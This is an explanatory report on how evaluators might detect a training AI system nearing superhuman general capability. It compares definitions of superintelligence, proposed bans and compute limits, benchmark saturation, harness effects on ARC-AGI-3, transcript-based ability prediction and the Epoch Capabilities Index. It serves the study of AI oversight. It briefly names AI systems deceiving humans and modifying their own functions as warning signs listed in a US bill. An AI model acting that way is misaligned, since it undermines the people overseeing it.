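# Judging whether an AI system in training is approaching superhuman general capability

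## What evaluators have to detect, and how early

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that outperforms the best human experts across most intellectual fields. A more exact term is superhuman general capability. "General capability" means how well a system performs across many unrelated kinds of intellectual task, and "superhuman" means better than the best humans. Programs surpassed every human player at chess and Go years ago, but AI systems have not been superhuman across most fields.

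In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence and require the government to pursue international agreements against it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty with the same aim. For a ban to stop only superintelligence, evaluators have to judge whether a system still in training is close to the forbidden level. They might work for the developer, a government institute or an international inspectorate.

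### How developers make a model, and when they can test it

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process adjusts the weights, and no one can tell from reading them what the model is able to do, so evaluators have to test it.

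In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text that the developers held back from training, so lower is better.

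Post-training follows and consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the model learns to reason at length, use tools and carry out whole tasks. The MIRI draft separates the two stages at about the same point and measures the size of both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs.

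A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Developers already save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Evaluators can test a checkpoint on separate machines while training continues. But testing takes time, so the results apply to an older version of the model by the time they arrive.

What an evaluator can learn depends on the stage of training. During pretraining, the loss is available continuously and takes almost no effort to read. Evaluators can also test a pretraining checkpoint on exam questions phrased as text to continue, but the checkpoint hasn't been trained on long tasks, so a poor result is weak evidence of what the same model will do after post-training. Evaluators can run the full range of tests on post-training checkpoints. Even then, the score depends on elicitation, the work of prompting, tooling and further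 training that makes a model show its full ability. Scher and colleagues leave prompting off their list of methods for creating frontier models because it doesn't change the weights, but it can still improve what a finished model achieves. A test result is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Where the definitions disagree

Most attempts to define the target start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI of roughly human ability, and place superintelligence somewhere above it. The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate a system on two dimensions: performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Above Level 0, which contains no AI, there are five levels:

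- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than 100% of humans.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills; physical tasks do not count. The protein-structure program AlphaFold has Level 5 in one field. Level 5 on most tasks is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The rating depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has released it, which suits an evaluator who wants to judge a model before release. But the scheme lacks a standard set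 of tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify a system unambiguously without one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google researchers, still reports a lack of empirical grounding that makes it hard for policymakers to write good rules.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did supply tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They drew ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading psychological model of human intelligence. These abilities include reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means that the system matches a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. They warn against relying on the total, since a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory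 would be badly impaired, and recommend reporting the score for each ability.

The score can't measure superintelligence, though, because its scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, well below that of a leading expert. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but they provide no test for it. They also never state whether performance under prompting is enough, a gap noted in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions. Two evaluators could therefore apply the same battery to the same checkpoint and report different scores because only one used careful elicitation.

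*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, sets the highest bar. It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as exceeding large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In its thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is fixed at 2010 because better tools keep raising human performance. Otherwise, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it.

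Legal drafts instead define superintelligence partly by what it could do to people. In the MIRI draft, ASI is any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The US bill combines a test of ability with a test of danger, and the wording of the ability test has changed. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the bill came out later in September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported a definition with "exceeds" alone. The change matters because, if "human" means a typical skilled adult, a system that matches people is at Level 2 of the DeepMind scheme, three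 levels below the one called superintelligence.

| Definition | Compared with whom | How broadly | What an evaluator could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual human | Most cognitive tasks | Scores against skilled people who took the same tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, superintelligence | Humans in general, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | Ten ability scores, up to a well-educated adult |
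| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks | No direct comparison, since nobody can assemble the rival group |
| Scher and colleagues, ASI | No one; the criterion is power to destroy humanity | Whatever that would take | Some of the component skills, tested separately |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | "Human" performance, not further specified | A broad range of domains | Test scores, once someone chooses the people and the domains |

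The largest disagreement is over which humans to compare the system with. A system could beat the best individual in every field and still fall short of what an entire research field achieves in a decade. An evaluator who waited for a system to meet the bar in *From AGI to ASI* would therefore raise no alarm about a Level 5 system. It is just as unclear what should count as one AI system. Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, but an evaluator will often test only one copy or a few. A test of one copy against one expert may therefore understate what the owner of a large data centre could do with the same weights.

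The difference between "most" and "virtually all" also matters in practice, because AI ability is so uneven. Genewein and colleagues list feats of current systems that include a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. They say the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman on many. A spectacular result in one field is therefore weak evidence of general capability. A remaining weakness is not reassuring either, because a system with one persistent gap may be dangerous even though it fails any definition that covers virtually all domains.

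Evaluators can observe a system's performance on chosen tasks against people who attempted the same tasks, its profile of strong and weak abilities, and particular skills that would matter as a system approaches superintelligence. The US bill lists some of these skills. According to Roll Call, it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. These are warning signs, and a system could show all three without being better than experts at most things. Evaluators cannot observe "100% of humans", "virtually all domains", or the ability to destroy humanity. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* goes further and calls superintelligence unpredictable by definition, since it could perform feats beyond any group of people.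 The working meaning of superintelligence given at the start, above the best experts across most fields, is close to Level 5. Evaluators can at least sample both parts of this definition by choosing fields and finding experts.

### Why a limit on superintelligence alone needs detection

Compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training, is much easier to police than ability. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them, so inspectors can hope to find and monitor them. The MIRI draft therefore prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. These limits are low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous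 ability, and that setting the limit too high would be disastrous. They also have the treaty presume that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors never have to recognise superintelligence themselves. But the treaty also stops a great deal else, including benefits that Scher and colleagues admit to giving up.

A limit meant to stop only superintelligence cannot provide safety in this way, because it has to allow everything below that level. One option is to fix a higher compute limit in advance, which requires knowing roughly how much compute produces the forbidden level. The limit would also have to be lowered over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year and cite another of about sixfold. If governments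 set the limit at a tenth of the compute that would be dangerous today, that margin would be gone in a little over two years at the threefold rate, or about fifteen months at the sixfold rate. Somebody would therefore have to keep measuring how close the permitted models have come to the forbidden level. The other option is to let training proceed and stop it when tests show that a system is near that level, which makes the limit only as reliable as the tests.

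Identifying a superintelligence correctly once it is finished is too late, because the MIRI draft forbids developing one as well as deploying it. The breach may well be accidental, since a developer trying to build a better programming assistant can pass the prohibited level without noticing. It is also hard to undo, because anyone who holds the file of model weights can copy it and run it elsewhere. Under the early summary of the US bill, a new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that works only while people still control the system. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty on superintelligence could not survive one failure. Arms control has usually had more room for failure than this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names as the model for the draft's first article, survived the arrival of nuclear weapons in India, Pakistan, Israel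 and North Korea.

So the alarm has to sound before the system reaches the level of capability that the alarm is meant to prevent. The time between the two, called lead time, has to be long enough for people to confirm the result, decide what to do and stop the training. Researchers dispute whether any usable warning will come.

Lead time can't be measured directly because it ends at an event that has not happened yet and, if the alarm works, never will. Evaluators can observe the gap in ability between a checkpoint and the forbidden level, but they must guess how quickly training will close it. Morris and colleagues caution that progress from one level to the next may be nonlinear, and that the ability to learn new skills could speed up the rest. Researchers at MIRI have a similar worry. They think AI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years,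 so they want to halt progress before that point, at a level that many definitions would still call human.

Four problems make it hard for evaluators to raise an alarm in time. Tests stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near the maximum. Once a system surpasses the best experts, evaluators have no stronger people to compare it with. Ability can rise suddenly between one checkpoint and the next. Finally, evaluators may not understand the work they are judging.

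## Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

The most common way to test a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators can run the same benchmark on every checkpoint and compare the results with those of earlier models. But benchmarks become less useful as the best models' scores cluster near the maximum, which is called saturation. This makes superhuman ability harder to detect, because most benchmarks only measure ability up to the level of a human expert or lower.

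### Why a test stops informing near its top

Suppose a test has 200 questions. A question that two models both answer correctly doesn't help determine which is better. When models score around 60%, dozens of questions can still separate them. A model that scores 96% has missed only eight questions, so a better model can improve on it only on those eight.

Some of the eight questions that the model missed may be faulty. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers all 200 questions correctly loses six marks and scores 97%. The model at 96% can therefore improve on only two questions. A score above 97% suggests that a model has learned the wrong answers, probably because the test leaked into its training data.

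Such faults are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 of 60 widely used benchmarks had documented quality problems, ranging from leaked questions to mislabelled answers. It also cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models most often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, had checks that rejected working repairs.

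The score also depends on chance, since a different 200 questions of the same difficulty would have produced a slightly different one. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For 96% on 200 questions, it is about 1.4 percentage points, or nearly three questions, which is more than the room left. By the conventional 95% criterion, even a model scoring 99% would fall just short of being reliably different from one scoring 96%. Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive, because both answered the same questions. But if they differ on only two questions, the same model would get both right half the time even if the two were equally able.

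So an evaluator who sees 97% on this test can't tell whether the system is slightly better than the model at 96% or far beyond any human. Something close to this has happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists the same score, 98.5%, for ten model releases between June and November 2026 in its *Results* table. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

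### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, *R*, and defined a saturation index as exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls to about 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors or less. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

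The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how the index adjusts for the size of a test. Very large tests have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated, so Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. A test of 200 questions is then treated as if it had 14. If the best model scores 97% on that test and the fifth best scores 94%, the index is 0.86 with the adjustment and 0.12 without it. The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of saturated ones, because when they tried the formula without the adjustment, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92) but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

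The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark would look saturated if five models were all stuck at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it can end. Slides from the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the work, give ARC-AGI-1 as an example where scores started rising again after a breakthrough.

Two popular remedies, hiding the questions and asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice, made no visible difference to saturation. However, only four benchmarks in the sample had hidden questions. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average. When the researchers considered all the factors together, age and size had the most consistent association with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years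 old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Large benchmarks have an advantage partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions.

Tests written by experts were slower to reach their ceiling than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, though models have since closed most of the gap to its maximum score. Keeping questions hidden is still useful because it stops models from memorising the answers, but it can't stop them from becoming good enough to solve the questions.

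### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

AI systems went from almost no successes on ARC-AGI-3 to its ceiling in less than six months. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means a system finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

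ARC Prize reports results from two setups. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, lets a model use its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
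|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

When Fable 5.2 was released, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, gave its standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, from the foundation's year-end results. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results table, where the scores for the other leading models match their adapted runs. The same column lists Sol's 7.8%, so anyone reading down it is comparing results from two different tests.

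The harness, the software that connects a model to a task, explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives it the credit. On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 points between July and September. Similar memory features also did much less for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

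Zeng and colleagues got GPT-5.6 Sol to score 95.35% on the public games without changing its weights. Their harness has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They reran weak games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the total somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 13%.

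A score therefore measures a model together with its setup. Evaluators should hold the setup fixed when comparing models, but when judging how close a system is to a forbidden level, they should take the highest score anyone can get from the weights, because a developer seeking ability would do the same. An inspector who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July with only the standard setup would have underestimated it badly. Part of the credit for a result like 95% belongs to the people who designed the harness, which matters for a theory of machine intelligence but much less for a treaty, since anyone who holds the weights can build the harness too.

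Whether a test is saturated can also depend on the setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's scores at its six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted setup, all six scores are between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the differences between levels nearly disappear.

A perfect score only puts a system level with the median successful player, drawn from people whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The raw data show that on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Evaluators can often keep a test useful after scores reach the ceiling by recording quantities that still vary, such as actions, time or cost. But these are small games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize said from the start that saturating them would not prove human-level general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation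 plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

### The Remote Labor Index, a test with room left

A high score on such games is weak evidence of ability at ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

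This index still separates the leading models clearly. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games but matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the index's projects. The ARC-AGI-3 score alone would give a misleading impression of the model's general capability, and the lower score is more informative.

The remaining room on the index may not last, since the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months and Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the result of models released about two months earlier. The scoring rule is a more basic limit, because it measures only whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. A design that barely matches the human version counts the same as one that no human could have produced. A score of 100% would mean that the system had at least equalled the professional on every project, which is strong evidence of broad competence, but it would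 not show whether the system was better than the professional, or by how much. In the DeepMind scheme of levels, the index could show that a system had passed the middle levels, but not how far beyond them it had gone.

### Writing harder tests

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators can turn to a harder one. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the old benchmark design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours. It considers this design obsolete and suggests dropping at least one of these features. Tests can use images, run for much longer, require work that only a human judge can grade, or go beyond what experts can do.

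AI models still do poorly on some tasks that involve images. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the assembly manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Tests like this help check the breadth of a system's ability. But they leave room for scores to rise because they target tasks where AI is still worse than ordinary people, so evaluators cannot use them to judge how far the system has advanced in other areas.

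To find room at the top, someone has to write very hard questions and know the answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that too few people can do this. In their model, how well a question separates the leading systems is

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the difficulty of the question, *c* is the ability of the leading systems, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models already know the question or its type. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals ability. A question far below the systems' level is useless because they all answer it, and one far above is useless because they all fail. As *c* rises, the useful questions are an ever harder few, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster.

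Their evidence is pay data on more than a thousand professionals who do evaluation and training work through micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. On average these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company has an interest in the conclusion.

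The data show that difficult judgement costs more, but they are far from showing that the cost accelerates as AI improves. The tasks were also a mixture of training and evaluation work, and benchmark questions may behave differently. A premium of this size looks affordable to a government or a frontier developer, and the constraint is more likely to be the number of qualified people and the months they need to write and check a test. Esposito and Zhang recall that systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release. A model reached 99.9% on the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 in about five months. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, are less worried about saturation, and in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* they discuss how AI can speed up the writing of new tests.

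That help would ease the shortage for a while, but the scarcity argument gets stronger as systems approach the ability of the best experts. An expert can set a question and supply its answer only if somebody knows the answer. Once the leading systems are more able than every potential author, nobody can write hard enough questions with known answers, however much they are paid. The remaining tasks are those whose solutions people can recognise without having found them, and these need a different kind of test.

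Esposito and Zhang also recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing how the test is made, who wrote it and how saturated it is. An international inspectorate could reasonably adopt this practice, since developers would otherwise train on its questions, but it would still have to replace the questions as models improved.

### Reading the work behind correct answers

A second response is to read the transcripts from old tests as well as the scores. A score records only whether an answer was right, while a transcript also contains the reasoning, tool use and false starts that led to it. These details can help distinguish between systems that solve the same problem, just as a teacher can read two students' correct solutions and tell which student would cope with a harder problem.

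*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tried this on past models, so the predictions could be checked against known results. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the next. They treated a question as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all answered it correctly. The prediction method used only correct solutions to these saturated questions to estimate each new model's ability on the remaining, harder ones. The researchers measured ability on the harder questions with an item response model, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together.

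The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and compares the ability they display. The researchers estimated a new model's ability by comparing its transcripts with those of earlier models whose ability they had already measured. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous group. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or relied on features such as length and style, did not reliably beat the baseline overall.

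That baseline assumes no progress from one half-year to the next, so it is easier to beat than a simple extrapolation of the trend would be. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four fields, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, which went back to early 2024.

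When the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts, the method's error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and by similar factors in cybersecurity and science. Developers often hide this reasoning from outsiders, so an inspectorate would want a right to see it. With the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline on coding tasks for all six closed models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

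The most serious failure came with the first reasoning models, which developers had trained to think at length before answering. When the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of those from early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for three models of the older kind and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The predictions for all five reasoning models were too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the text accounted for only part of it.

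A new way of working seems to have misled the judges by changing how a transcript relates to ability. Greater ability alone did not cause this, since in the main experiment the error of pairwise judging did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest earlier one. Being misled by new ways of working is a bad flaw in a warning system, because a new training method is one of the likelier causes of a sudden advance, and pairwise judging could then rate a capable system as ordinary. An unexpectedly high estimate would be a good reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, but a low one should not reassure anybody if the developer has changed how it trains.

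## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, and models released years apart have often never taken the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It currently uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written with funding from Google DeepMind, describes the method. A single score is attractive for a treaty because its drafters could write a maximum into the text.

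### How the index works

The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A mark of 70% shows more ability on a hard exam than on an easy one, so the theory estimates ability and difficulty together, as in the transcript study described earlier.

In the index, AI models take the place of students, and each benchmark counts as one large question with partial marks. Every model has an ability, *C*. Every benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

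1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

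A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the computer no release dates or training costs, so they found the steady rise in ability over time without assuming it.

The search can't determine where zero lies or how large a point is, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add ten to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, the same two models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65. Saying that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore meaningless, since the figure would be 46% on the paper's scale.

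### An example with three models and two benchmarks

Suppose an older model has taken only benchmark A, a newer model has taken only benchmark B, and a model released between them has taken both. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that both slopes are known to be 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

*C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *a*,

where *p* is the score as a fraction.

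| | Score on A (difficulty 120) | Score on B (difficulty 148) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not taken (6% expected) | 120 |
| Middle model | 80% | 20% | 134 |
| Newer model | not taken (96% expected) | 60% | 152 |

Only A's difficulty, 120, is chosen freely. The older model scored 50% on A, so its ability is also 120. The middle model scored 80% on A, which puts its ability about 14 points higher, at 134. It scored 20% on B, so B's difficulty is about 14 points above the model's ability, at 148. The newer model scored 60% on B, which puts its ability 4 points above B's difficulty, at 152. The newer model is therefore 32 points more able than the older one, although they took no test in common. The formula also gives the score each would probably have got on the other's test.

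The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 15% on B instead of 20%, the difficulty of B and the ability of the newer model would both be about 3.5 points higher, even with the newer model's own score unchanged. Four scores are also too few to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed. A real index needs many models that have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

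### Why middling scores are the most useful

When a model's ability rises by one point, its expected score rises by about *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.03 at 97%, so the same gain in ability moves the score nearly nine times less at 97%. The standard error of the score, introduced earlier, also shrinks near the top, but more slowly. Dividing it by the rate at which the score rises gives the standard error of the estimated ability on a test of *n* questions:

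1 / (*a*√(*n* *p*(1 − *p*))).

Statisticians define information as one over the square of this error, so it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). With 200 questions and a slope of 0.1, the error is 1.4 points at a score of 50% and 4.1 points at 97%. A test on which the model scored 97% would need about 1,700 questions to be as precise as a 200-question test on which it scored 50%. Epoch AI assumes the noise in benchmark scores shrinks in the same way near 0% and 100%, so high scores carry little weight in the ECI too.

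According to the formula and its published slopes, a model at 162 should score 97% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 should score 99.7%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same two models should score 79% and 91%, a gap that is much easier to see. A benchmark with a shallow slope is less precise at its best point but stays useful for longer as models improve.

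### The current readings

*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on November 11, 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. The other scores in this table come from a September update by Epoch AI, which also gives 90% credible intervals. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
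|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

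The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, the interval for Claude Fable 5's score covers more than five months of progress. An alarm set at a fixed score could therefore go off months early or late because of measurement error alone.

The readings also change when the data or the method changes. In an August table from Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 was at 161.0, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead at 161.3. By September their order had reversed. Claude Fable 5's interval was also narrower in September, probably in part because the method changed. The August table gave GPT-5 an interval of its own, while the September table treats its score of 150 as exact.

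Fable 5.2's score of 174 is high for its date. Extending the trend to mid-November gives 168.0, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model is 164.5 to 174.1, which puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the range. If the old trend still held, a new leader would score above that range about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra was also about three points above the trend. Together, the two models are some evidence that progress has sped up, but not enough to establish it.

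Ho and colleagues tested how well such a speed-up could be detected. They simulated benchmark scores with the pace of progress suddenly doubling, fitted the index to those scores, and looked for a bend in the trend. With moderate noise, they found the bend within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. A treaty that halted training whenever the trend seemed to bend would stop a lot of ordinary progress. If a system were close to the limit, a delay of two to three months would also use up much of the lead time.

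### What the choice of benchmarks does to a reading

A single score per model is useful only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the rest, and they mostly do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions from Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation in actual scores on average. The formula's errors differed by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with more image tests would have ranked the two companies' models differently.

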